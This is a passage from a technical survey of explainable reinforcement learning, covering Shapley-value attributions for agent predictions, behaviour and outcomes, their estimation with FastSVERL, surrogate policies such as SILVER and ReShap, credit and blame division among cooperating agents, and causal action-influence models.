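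The meaning of the Shapley values depends on which function the engineers applied SHAP to. If they applied it to a value function, the Shapley values explain a prediction, as in Gridworld-A, but not why the agent acted or what its action achieved. If they applied it to a policy that outputs an action probability or a continuous setting such as a valve position, the Shapley values explain the agent's behaviour but not its performance.

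When a policy outputs one of several discrete actions, SHAP may also average the numbers that represent those actions when it hides a feature. If North is 1 and West is 4, the average could be 2.5, which isn't an action. SVERL avoids this by dividing each action's probability among the state features instead.

Such analyses can still help an operator who reads them as explanations of behaviour. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) ran SHAP on a policy that controls industrial air compressors. System pressure and forecast demand influenced its decisions most, and readings from individual compressors had less influence. An engineer would expect this from a controller that has to maintain pressure and prepare for demand. If an irrelevant reading had strongly influenced the decisions, that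 would have suggested a problem with the policy.

The engineers also plotted each feature's credit against its value, to check that the policy responded to pressure in a physically plausible way, and broke down single decisions to look for faults. Besides using SHAP, they fed the policy hand-made extreme situations and measured how sensitive its output was to small changes in each input. Comparing the two controllers' performance showed that the policy used about 4% less energy than the existing controller, which the attributions could not have shown.

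Running SHAP on a value function has a narrower use in helping an operator decide where to look first. If a power-grid controller's predicted return drops suddenly, the attributions can show which readings are associated with the drop. But SHAP would also divide up a wrong prediction, such as the 2.71 for holding speed from the car that trained without pedestrians, as if it were correct.

An explanation of the outcome could expose the mistake if the simulator used to calculate the outcome includes pedestrians. Suppose this car always holds its speed at the van but brakes in a fifth of all the states it visits. With no features visible at the van, it would brake there a fifth of the time, for an expected return of 0.2 × 1.71 + 0.8 × (−1.88), or −1.16. With all its features visible, it holds its speed and gets −1.88. The features' Shapley values therefore add up to −0.72, so the car does worse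 at the van when it can see the features than when it can't. A negative total gives an operator good reason to distrust the policy in that state.

### Why a feature matters and what to do about it

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes but doesn't explain why, and people tend to supply a reason themselves. In the 2023 analysis of the taxi, the column seemed to contribute much less to the return than the row. The researchers explained that a taxi that knew its column but not its row might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong square and receive the penalty. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. The column had contributed more, and their explanation had considered only some of the coalitions. They had found it plausible until they discovered the mistake, and an operator under time pressure is unlikely to be more careful.

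One remedy is to test each reason as a hypothesis. On a small Minesweeper board, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek found that two unopened squares with mines under them made negative contributions to the return. They suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check, they calculated Shapley values for the agent's behaviour, and these were positive for opening each unopened square. An operator would need time and training to carry out this second analysis.

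A value of zero is also easy to misread. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can be central to how the environment works but get no credit for performance, because the agent does not need it to choose well. In Gridworld-A, the row determines how many moves remain, yet its contribution to the return is zero. Likewise, if a car braked in every state, the wet road would get no credit for the outcome, although it lengthens the stopping distance. An operator who concluded from that zero that the weather was irrelevant could be dangerously wrong.

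A negative Shapley value also does not mean that the operator should remove the feature. The taxi's policy is optimal, so hiding information from it can never raise its return. Adding the destination does no harm when the other three features are already available. Its negative value comes entirely from coalitions in which other features are missing, and the real taxi always observes all four. Hiding the destination would gain nothing now, and after pickup the taxi would lack the information it needs to deliver the passenger.

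In some tasks, the Shapley values do indicate a sensible action. Beechey and colleagues analysed a game in which an agent rolls two dice, may reroll either or both, and wins if they add up to at least 10 when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 lowers the predicted return by 0.22 and the 6 raises it by 0.23, and the best policy rerolls only the 3. In every state of this game, a die gets a negative value exactly when the best policy rerolls it. Beechey and colleagues leave open how to use this pattern to guide decisions in general. A doctor who learns that a patient's age lowers the predicted return, for example, cannot change the age the way the agent can reroll a die.

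The method also credits only features that the agent observes. At the parked van, it would leave out the pedestrian, just as a saliency map would. It doesn't show how far away the van would have to be before the car stopped braking. Beechey and colleagues caution that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists conflicts with people's intuitions about causes as a known limitation of Shapley-based attributions. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) consider user studies essential for finding out whether the values help people make better decisions.

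## Estimating Shapley values for large policies

A grid with two features needs four characteristic values, one for each subset of the features. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so 16 features have 65,536 and 36 have almost 69 billion. For every subset, the program also has to average over all the states the agent might be in. Beechey and colleagues' Minesweeper board, with 16 features and roughly 175,000 states, is about the limit of exact calculation.

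Faster computers would ease that limit, but someone would still have to assume what a policy would do with a feature hidden, and the attributions depend on that assumption.

### One right turn, two explanations

Beechey and colleagues show this with the road-sign car at its first junction, where the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles. They imagine two agents that behave identically when the whole sign is visible. Agent A follows the arrow, or turns at random if the arrow is hidden. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10 miles.

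| At the first junction | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right, whole sign visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the arrow visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the distance visible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of the arrow** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of the distance** | **0** | **0.25** |

For Agent B, the arrow adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, for an average of 0.25. An operator could not tell the two agents apart by watching them drive, because both always see the whole sign.

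Explanations of outcomes depend on the same assumption. At the second junction, the arrow gets all 5 points of credit for Agent A's return, but for Agent B's return, the arrow and the distance get 2.5 points each.

### Three ways to fill in a hidden feature

To explain a trained policy, a program usually fills in the hidden features with sampled values and averages the policy's output. With marginal sampling, it keeps the known features and copies the hidden ones from a randomly chosen state the agent has visited. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, uses marginal sampling.

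Suppose a car's network steers by the arrow alone. When only the distance is known, the program tries right and left arrows equally often, and the car turns right half the time. The attributions are therefore 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, the same as Agent A's. Marginal sampling always gives zero credit to a feature that the policy doesn't use. But it also feeds the network a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles, which doesn't exist on this route. The network's response to such an impossible state may have nothing to do with how it drives.

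Conditional sampling avoids impossible states by using only visited states that match the known features. It produces Agent B's attributions of 0.25 each, so the distance gets credit even though the network does not use it.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional sampling. They argue that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so unused features are rare, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They also accept that the choice may depend on the user. An operator who wants to anticipate the car's turns can learn from the conditional values that the distance is informative, but the same values would mislead one who wants to know what happens if the distance reading is faulty, since this car would turn right whatever the reading was.

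Causal sampling treats the known features as if someone had set them, and works out how the hidden ones would change as a result. For the road sign, it gives the same result as marginal sampling, because repainting the arrow would not change the distance. The two methods differ when one feature affects another. For example, when a robot arm bends a joint, its hand moves, which changes the hand's distance from an object. Marginal sampling counts only the joint angle's direct effect on the policy's output, while causal sampling also counts its indirect effect through the distance.

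*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two methods on a policy that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy observes eight features: the target angle, the lever's angle, three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, and the hand's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever. The researchers ran the policy on a real arm for 15 episodes and explained its actions at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. For causal sampling, they had to specify which features affect which. They ordered the features from causes to effects, with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle.

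Marginal sampling gave more credit to the distances. While the arm was pulling, the distances received over half of the credit for three of the policy's four outputs. Causal sampling generally gave more credit to the joint angles, which Remman and colleagues found more intuitive because the policy controls the joints directly. But at the moment of grasping, causal sampling gave the lever's angle the least credit overall, even though the policy needs the lever's position to guide the grasp. The researchers think some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the ordering.

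Their software also forced them to make two doubtful assumptions. They had to place the target somewhere in the ordering, although it affects none of the other features, and treat the joints as a cause of the gripper's opening. The first assumption probably did little harm, because the target got about the same credit under both methods. But nobody knows the correct credit for this arm, so the case for causal sampling depends on the researchers' intuition about three moments. An operator with two explanation tools could see different credit for the same action even if both worked properly.

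### FastSVERL

The number of subsets does not depend on the sampling method. A common shortcut is to sample some of the subsets and average the results, but this has to be repeated for each state. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek published in November 2025, instead trains neural networks to make the estimates for all states, using conditional sampling. Once trained, it produces an explanation in a single pass through a network, which should be fast enough for a live decision.

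One network, the characteristic model, learns to predict what the policy would do with features hidden. The program takes a visited state, replaces a random selection of its features with a value that never occurs, and trains the network to predict the policy's action probability in the full state. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.3 in another, and the two states are equally common and differ only in distance. When the distance is hidden, the network receives the same input for both, so its squared error is smallest when it predicts 0.6, the average that the characteristic function requires.

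Another network, the Shapley model, takes a state and an action and outputs one number φ̂ᵢ for each feature. Training makes these numbers match the effect of each subset C as closely as possible, by minimising

[π_C(s, a) − π_∅(s, a) − Σ φ̂ᵢ]²

where the sum runs over the features in C, and π_∅ is the action's probability when no features are known. The program picks very small and very large subsets most often, using weights taken from the Shapley formula. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values, provided that they add up to the correct total.

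The network's estimated Shapley values seldom add up to the required total, so the program divides the difference equally among the features. If three features get 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04 but should total 0.50, it adds 0.02 to each. This efficiency correction fixes the total but can leave the individual values wrong, and a feature whose true value is zero may get a nonzero one. Beechey and Şimşek prove that sufficiently flexible networks, trained perfectly, would give exact Shapley values for behaviour and predictions.

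Shapley values for outcomes are harder to estimate because hiding a feature can change the agent's action and everything that happens afterwards. Each combination of a state and a subset of features is a separate learning problem. Even a small version of Mastermind with 53 states and 8 features has 13,568 such combinations.

FastSVERL handles every combination of visible features with one "conditioned policy", which takes the state to be explained and the list of visible features as extra inputs. This policy follows the original one except in the state to be explained, where it chooses actions using the characteristic model's probabilities. A single value network then learns the expected return for every combination.

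Engineers can train that network on new experience collected by running the conditioned policy. This policy deliberately acts on incomplete information, so they would need a simulator for safety-critical work. They can also reuse the agent's old experience, which made training faster in the tests but only works if the old data cover the situations the conditioned policy would meet. Beechey and Şimşek have not proved that this part of the method converges.

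### Learning from another policy's data

Data from earlier versions of the policy also cause a problem for the other networks, which should average over the states that the current policy visits. FastSVERL therefore weights each record by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the earlier policy's probability. If the current policy would brake with probability 0.9 and the earlier one with probability 0.3, a record of braking has a weight of three.

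The correction is rough because it compares how the policies act in a state but not how often they reach it. In the small Mastermind game, it reduced the error, but the estimates were still less accurate than those from the present policy's own data. In a seven-state grid, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, and helped only after the program rescaled them within each batch. The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities, which a training log can supply but a hospital's records of doctors' decisions would not.

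If the policy is still learning, its explanations can become outdated. Beechey and Şimşek trained the policy and the explanation networks together. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly. With ten or more, errors stayed relatively low.

### Accuracy and cost

In the small Mastermind game, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values. For explanations of outcomes, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, though networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values. With an error just under 0.01, a typical estimate would still be off by nearly 0.1, which is a lot for an attribution of, say, 0.125. Errors were also low in a game with 15 features and over 100,000 states, where exact values were available only for behaviour and predictions.

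They then tried three much larger games. The table shows the results for explanations of behaviour.

| Features | States, at least | Subsets of features | Training updates, characteristic model | Training updates, Shapley model | Final loss, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 17 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0010 |
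| 36 | 280 billion | 69 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0019 |

The number of updates hardly changed, even though the largest game has about 4,000 times as many subsets as the smallest. But nobody can calculate exact values for these games, so the accuracy of the explanations is unknown. A low final loss shows that the Shapley model agrees with the characteristic model, including any errors in it. For outcomes, the final loss rose from 0.16 in the smallest of the three games to 0.76 in the largest, although the rewards were also larger in that game.

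In one position of the largest game, the estimates gave most credit to the guesses that narrowed down the code and none to the empty rows. This is plausible, but the explanation of the taxi's column and row also seemed plausible until the researchers found that they had swapped the values.

Training the characteristic model takes a large share of the computation, but Beechey and Şimşek found a way to skip it when explaining behaviour or predictions. At each training step, the program picks one visited state that matches the visible features and uses the policy's output there in place of the average. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact characteristic values. It saved little time when explaining outcomes, where most of the computation goes into learning the returns.

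All of these tests used games and artificial grids with discrete states. Readings such as blood pressure vary continuously, so few or no recorded states will exactly match a given set of values. Beechey and Şimşek describe estimating the averages in that case as a key challenge.

### SILVER

Even accurate attributions explain only one state at a time. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use them to build a simple substitute for the whole policy. Their method, SILVER, calculates attributions for many visited states and treats each state's attributions as the coordinates of a point. It groups these points into one cluster per action and looks for points about halfway between two clusters, where the policy should be close to switching actions. It then fits a linear equation to the states that those points came from.

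Li and colleagues tested SILVER on two classic control tasks and report that the substitutes performed as well as the original policies. One task was balancing a pole on a cart, for which one of the equations was:

f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their rates of change. The sign of f determines whether to push the cart left or right. An engineer can see at once that, per unit, the pole's angle counts about five times as much as the cart's position.

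SILVER assumes that states with similar attributions lead to the same action, which becomes unreliable when there are more than two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) keeps the boundary points but labels each one with the action the original policy would take there. It uses one point for each pair of actions, so the substitute policy was trained on only 36 states for a game with 9 actions and 153 for a game with 18.

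Their results show how far fidelity and performance can diverge. One substitute chose the same action as the original policy in 82.9% of states but played Ms Pac-Man badly. Another matched its original policy in only 54.7% of states but played Road Runner better than that policy did.

### ReShap

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao drop the boundary points. The program runs the trained policy for 1,000 episodes, records every state and the action taken in it, and fits a substitute to these records. It also calculates attributions for the recorded states, but only to describe which features the policy depends on, not to select training states. The substitute would be the same without the attributions, so a good substitute is not evidence that they are correct.

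The paper compares decision trees with two kinds of equation. Logistic regression scores each action and picks the one with the highest score, while linear regression calculates one number and rounds it to the number of an action. The table gives each substitute's return as a percentage of the original policy's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the original policies.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
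|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar landing, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar landing, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar landing, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The table leaves out A2C for the two video games because those policies took the same action in every state, which any substitute can copy. Linear regression did badly because the numbering of actions is arbitrary. For a state that calls for either action 2 or action 8, it may predict 5, an unrelated action.

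For the DQN lunar lander, the tree chose the same action as the policy in 78.0% of states and logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet logistic regression earned about twice the policy's return, while the tree earned less than half of it. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity to the policy as secondary. This suits engineers who want to replace the network, but as an explanation of the network, even the tree would give the wrong action in more than one state in five.

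The substitutes are also less readable than they first appear. For the video games, a neural network condenses the screen into 16 numbers with no stated meaning, so an operator cannot relate a test such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" to anything in the game. The lunar lander's features are physical quantities, and its PPO tree begins with a sensible test of vertical speed. However, the printed trees, including the Ms Pac-Man tree in the paper's study with people, show only the top three levels. The table's scores come from the full trees.

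## Using Shapley values to divide a team's Q-value among agents

Several cars at a junction, or several controllers on one power grid, may share a single reward. The team then has one Q-value, which is the expected return when each agent takes a particular action. An operator supervising the team may want to know how much of that return each agent accounts for. Shapley values can divide the return this way if we treat the agents, rather than the state features, as the players.

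Suppose controllers A and B regulate the voltage in neighbouring parts of a grid. The expected return is 4 if only A works, 2 if only B works, 10 if both work and 0 if neither does.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6** | **4** |

Together, the controllers achieve 4 more than the sum of their separate results, and each gets half of this extra.

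Equal shares of 5 would ignore the difference between the controllers. Another common scheme, the difference reward, credits each agent with what the team would lose without it. That gives A 8 and B 6, which add up to 14 although the team only achieves 10. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this surplus matters when the credits serve as training targets. But difference rewards take much less computation, because they need one comparison per agent, while exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ⁻¹ per agent in a team of n, or 512 in a team of ten.

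### Shapley Q-values as a training signal

Researchers first divided Q-values among agents to train them, not to explain them. If every agent receives the full team reward, an agent that did nothing useful gets the same signal as one that did all the work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, therefore give each agent its own share of the team's Q-value. The share is the agent's average marginal contribution:

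Q(s, actions of C and i) − Q(s, actions of C)

Here C is the group of agents that joined before agent i. A neural network estimates this difference directly from the state and the agents' actions, with zeros for agents that have not joined yet. The program samples a few joining orders and averages the estimates.

Each agent then adjusts its policy to increase its own share. To keep the shares realistic, training also pushes their sum towards the team's reward plus the discounted sum of the shares in the next state. This ties only the sum to the observed reward, so if the team's Q-value is 10, shares of 5 and 5 fit as well as 6 and 4. The team never runs with an agent missing, so training never measures the values of 4 and 2 that the agents would achieve alone, which are needed to calculate the correct shares of 6 and 4.

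The method also assumes that two separate groups achieve at least as much merged as apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that no group could then do better by leaving the team. That conclusion needs a stronger condition, called convexity, under which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In the parliament described earlier, merging never reduces what groups achieve, but any two parties can win a vote worth 1 by themselves, while their Shapley values add up to only 2/3. Cars at a crowded junction may not meet even the weaker condition, since one more car can delay all the others.

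The method avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes in its hardest traffic test, which had up to 20 simulated cars at four connected junctions. The best of four alternatives avoided them in 85.3%. One alternative did slightly better than the method on the easiest version of the test.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the credits made sense in a game where three predators chase one prey. They expected predators closer to the prey to get more credit, and found a correlation of 0.32 between credit and closeness, compared with 0.01 to 0.13 for the other methods. Even at 0.32, closeness accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in credit. Closeness is also an imperfect standard, because a distant predator may be blocking the prey's escape.

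### SHAQ and equal credit

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, adapt the idea to Q-learning. Their algorithm reduces the following error after each step:

R + γ Σ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ) − Σ δᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

R is the team's reward and Qᵢ is agent i's share. The weight δᵢ is 1 if the agent took the action with its highest Qᵢ. Otherwise, a network estimates the weight from randomly sampled coalitions. An older method, VDN, adds up the agents' values, which amounts to setting every weight to 1. SHAQ was compared with other methods on six of the harder maps in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. It beat every other method on five maps and all but one on the sixth.

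In another predator game, two agents that were capturing a prey got credits of 4.29 and 4.06. Two that stood beside a prey without capturing it got 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far away got 2.47 and 2.84. This ranking of their contributions seems sensible.

However, the theory behind SHAQ gives every agent an equal share when all of them act optimally, whatever their roles. If A and B both acted optimally, each would get 5, not 6 and 4. Even an agent that could add nothing would get a full share, which violates the nullity axiom. Wang and colleagues regard equal shares as extremely fair, but an operator who saw 5 and 5 could not conclude that losing either controller would harm the grid equally. A drop in one agent's share is more informative because it suggests the agent has departed from its best action. Wang and colleagues mention detecting attacks on industrial controllers as a possible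 use.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied these methods to voltage control in power distribution networks. In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the original Shapley Q-value method makes training much slower and less stable, so they divide half of the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley values. A and B would then get 5.5 and 4.5. They report better results than existing methods, particularly on robot tasks that require close coordination. However, the mixture is a worse explanation than Shapley values alone, because an agent that added nothing to this team would still get 2.5.

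*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) studies systems where a planner directs several workers. It describes its credits as an approximation of Shapley values, but calculates each worker's credit by removing only that worker and measuring the change in reward. This is a difference reward, so A would get 8 and B would get 6.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studies teams in which engineers control only some of the agents, as can happen on a smart grid. Its "Shapley Machines" build the Shapley axioms into training. To satisfy efficiency, for example, each agent's reward is the team's reward minus the part that the other agents' values account for. The method improved learning and cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. However, it relies on estimates of the whole team's return, made by looking different numbers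 of steps ahead, rather than measuring what a subset of the agents could achieve alone. The framework also includes the "Banzhaf Machine", a variant that drops the efficiency axiom. Relaxing axioms sometimes improved performance, so the credits that train a team best may not add up to what the team achieved.

### Measuring contributions after training

To explain a trained team's behavior, engineers can instead measure each agent's contribution by running the team with some agents disabled. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) pick a random group that includes the agent, run one episode with that agent and one without it, and record the difference in team reward. They average this difference over many repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions per agent, the calculation took about ten hours for a team of five on a desktop processor.

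The researchers tested the method on a game in which six agents harvest apples. Five agents had similar Shapley values, and the sixth's was close to zero. Recordings showed the sixth agent wandering without picking anything. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible Shapley value alone, because the researchers tested its prediction and it held.

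An "absent" agent still needs some behaviour, just as a hidden feature still needs a value. Heuillet and colleagues tried making it stand still, move at random, or copy another agent's actions. In the harvesting game, the average gap between standing still and copying was 73.1 reward units. Five useful agents sharing a reward of 450 would get about 90 each, so the choice of behaviour can change most of an agent's credit.

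The researchers prefer replacement agents that stand still because random movement disrupts the game and, in their view, lowers the Shapley values through penalties. The values are probably also lower because randomly moving replacements collected some apples by chance. By the efficiency property, the values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward with every agent replaced, so any reward the replacements collect reduces the total.

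The choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose each grid controller has a simple backup, and A's is much better than B's. The table compares switching a controller off with replacing it with its backup.

| | Absent controller is off | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Return with neither A nor B | 0 | 6 |
| Return with A only | 4 | 7 |
| Return with B only | 2 | 9 |
| Return with both | 10 | 10 |
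| **Shapley value of A** | **6** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **4** | **3** |

A matters more than B if a failed controller shuts off, but less if a backup takes over. The operator should choose the comparison that matches what would happen in a failure. *MACIE* (2025), for example, lets absent agents follow a baseline policy.

Heuillet and colleagues stress that their values are averages over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or action. In a safety-critical team, an average can hide a rare but vital contribution. A reserve controller that prevents a blackout once in a thousand episodes could have an average contribution near zero, and an operator who removed it as superfluous would notice no difference for a long time. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for particular states in which the agents'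 decisions do not fit together.

### Dividing the blame

After a poor result, an operator may want to know which agents were responsible. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the total blame as the best possible expected return minus the return of the agents' actual policies. They then calculate how much each group of agents could have improved the return by changing its own policies while the others kept theirs. The agents' Shapley values, computed from these improvements, add up to the total blame.

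They prove that this division can penalise an agent for improving. Suppose two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The team's return is 0 if both choose 0, 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 otherwise. At first both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the return to 2 alone, so each gets a blame of 1. Agent 1 then switches to action 1, which raises the return to 0.9. Agent 2 can no longer raise the return alone, so agent 1 gets all the remaining blame, and its share rises from 1 to 1.1.

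| Method | Blame when both choose 0 (agent 1, agent 2) | Blame after agent 1 improves (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1 | 1.1, 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 2, 2 | 1.1, 0 |
| Average participation | 1, 1 | 0.73, 0 |
| **Return actually lost** | **2** | **1.1** |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to what it could have gained alone. An agent's blame never rises when the agent improves, but the total can exceed the actual loss, as it does in the first column. In a test with four agents, the method assigned no blame for failures that at least two agents had to change their actions together to avoid. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation, which never assigns more blame than the loss but may leave some unassigned. They prove that any method that distributes exactly the full loss, treats equal agents equally and assigns no blame to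 agents who made no difference will sometimes penalise improvement.

One test resembles an operator supervising a policy. One agent steers across a grid, and a second can override it for a small penalty, using a model of how the first behaves. Under Shapley values, the second agent could receive less blame with an incorrect model than with a correct one. A hospital or power-grid company that judged its operators by such scores could penalise them for understanding the policy well.

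Investigators also seldom know the agents' exact policies and have to estimate them from records. In the tests, applying Shapley values to these estimates typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates became more uncertain. Assigning the lowest blame consistent with the records avoids this, but blames agents too little.

This kind of blame also does not account for rules. In an example from the paper, one driver runs a stop sign and can do nothing else to prevent a crash, while another drives legally but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The method assigns more blame to the second driver. An accident investigator would need to consider the traffic rules separately.

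### From credit to reasons

Even a correct division of the team's Q-value shows only which agents mattered, not why they acted as they did. In a StarCraft battle, SHAQ gave a credit of only 0.84 to an agent that was facing away from the enemy and out of range. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent contributed almost nothing. But the agent might have lost sight of the enemy, retreated because it was damaged, or had a steering fault. An operator would respond differently in each case, and the credit doesn't show which one occurred. Dividing the probability of the agent's action among its own state features, as SVERL does, could narrow the possible causes.

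An action can also be wrong despite getting high credit, because credits based on a learned Q-value inherit its errors. For example, in a team of cars trained without pedestrians, a car that held its speed past the parked van could get high credit for keeping traffic moving.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to explaining one decision. In a simulated case of sepsis, a clinician followed an AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation and the treatment failed. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. The analysis attributes 45.6% of the effect of switching treatments to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition. It then uses Shapley values to divide the 45.6% between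 the clinician and the AI. This shows a doctor how vasopressors would have helped, but not why the AI recommended ventilation.

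## Explaining actions with a causal model of their effects

A causal model describes the steps by which an action leads to a result, with equations for the size of each effect. Shapley values divide up credit but don't describe these steps. An operator who asks why the car brakes near the parked van may want to know that braking lowers the car's speed, which shortens its stopping distance and so prevents a collision.

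### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables, such as the weather, get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

For the car, rain and the pedestrian could be exogenous, while speed, stopping distance and collision are endogenous. With made-up numbers, two of the equations might be:

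stopping distance in metres = 0.010 × speed² on a dry road, or 0.015 × speed² on a wet one

collision = 1 if a pedestrian steps out and the stopping distance is over 30 m, otherwise 0

At 50 km/h on the wet road, the car needs 37.5 m to stop and would hit a pedestrian. To find out what would happen at 40 km/h, we set the speed to 40 km/h, ignoring the equation that normally determines it, and recalculate everything that depends on speed. Researchers call this an intervention. The stopping distance falls to 24 m and there is no collision. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a probability distribution for the exogenous variables to the causal model and shows how to write any standard reinforcement-learning environment in this form.

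Setting a variable is different from observing it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill, but their impression is not in the records. In the records, patients on aggressive treatment then do worse, even if the treatment helps them. A causal model can estimate the treatment's effect correctly by setting the treatment regardless of the doctor's impression, but only if the model or the data account for that impression in some way.

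### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020) adds the agent's actions to a structural causal model. In the resulting action influence model, each arrow is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The car's speed, for example, would have one equation for braking and another for holding speed. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

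Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers or attack. Producing an explanation takes three phases.

Someone who knows the game draws the causal graph by specifying which variables affect which others under each action. For example, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains soldiers. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of such effects much more easily than their size, and can test their assumptions against data.

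**Learning the equations.** While the agent trains, a program stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then fits a regression for each equation to random batches of these records. A record in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation for that action, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The agent learns no model of the game, so the equations are needed to work out the effects of an action it didn't take.

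The program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. For building a depot, the chain runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A "complete" explanation includes every variable on the chain. A "minimally complete" one includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the last variable before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. The two explanations are the same for building a depot because the chain has no other variables.

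### "Why not build barracks?"

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a player asks why it didn't build barracks. The program compares the current state with the conditions under which the model predicts the agent would build barracks.

| Variable | Present state | Conditions for choosing barracks | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 | No |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 | Yes, as the difference |
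| Barracks | 2 | 2 | No |
| Soldiers | 22 | 22 | No |
| Destroyed enemy units | 10 | 10 | Yes, as a goal |
| Destroyed enemy buildings | 7 | 7 | Yes, as a goal |

The program drops variables with the same value in both columns, but it always keeps the rewards because they show what the action is for. A template then turns the result into a sentence: a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

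This sentence omits the most useful information: the agent has one depot and would move on to barracks once it had three. It also omits the soldiers, because their number is 22 in both columns. But the soldiers are the only link between depots and destroyed enemies, and a player who doesn't know that depots limit the size of the army would not understand why the agent builds more of them.

It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Madumal and colleagues describe it as the optimal number of depots, but their formal definition keeps the inputs to the rejected action at their current values and simulates only what follows from that action, and building barracks does not produce depots.

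### How well the model predicts the agent

A model that can't predict an agent's next action is unlikely to help a person predict it. Madumal and colleagues therefore tested whether their equations could predict the agent's next action. For each equation, a program predicts the next value of the variable and compares it with the present value. The program then picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change.

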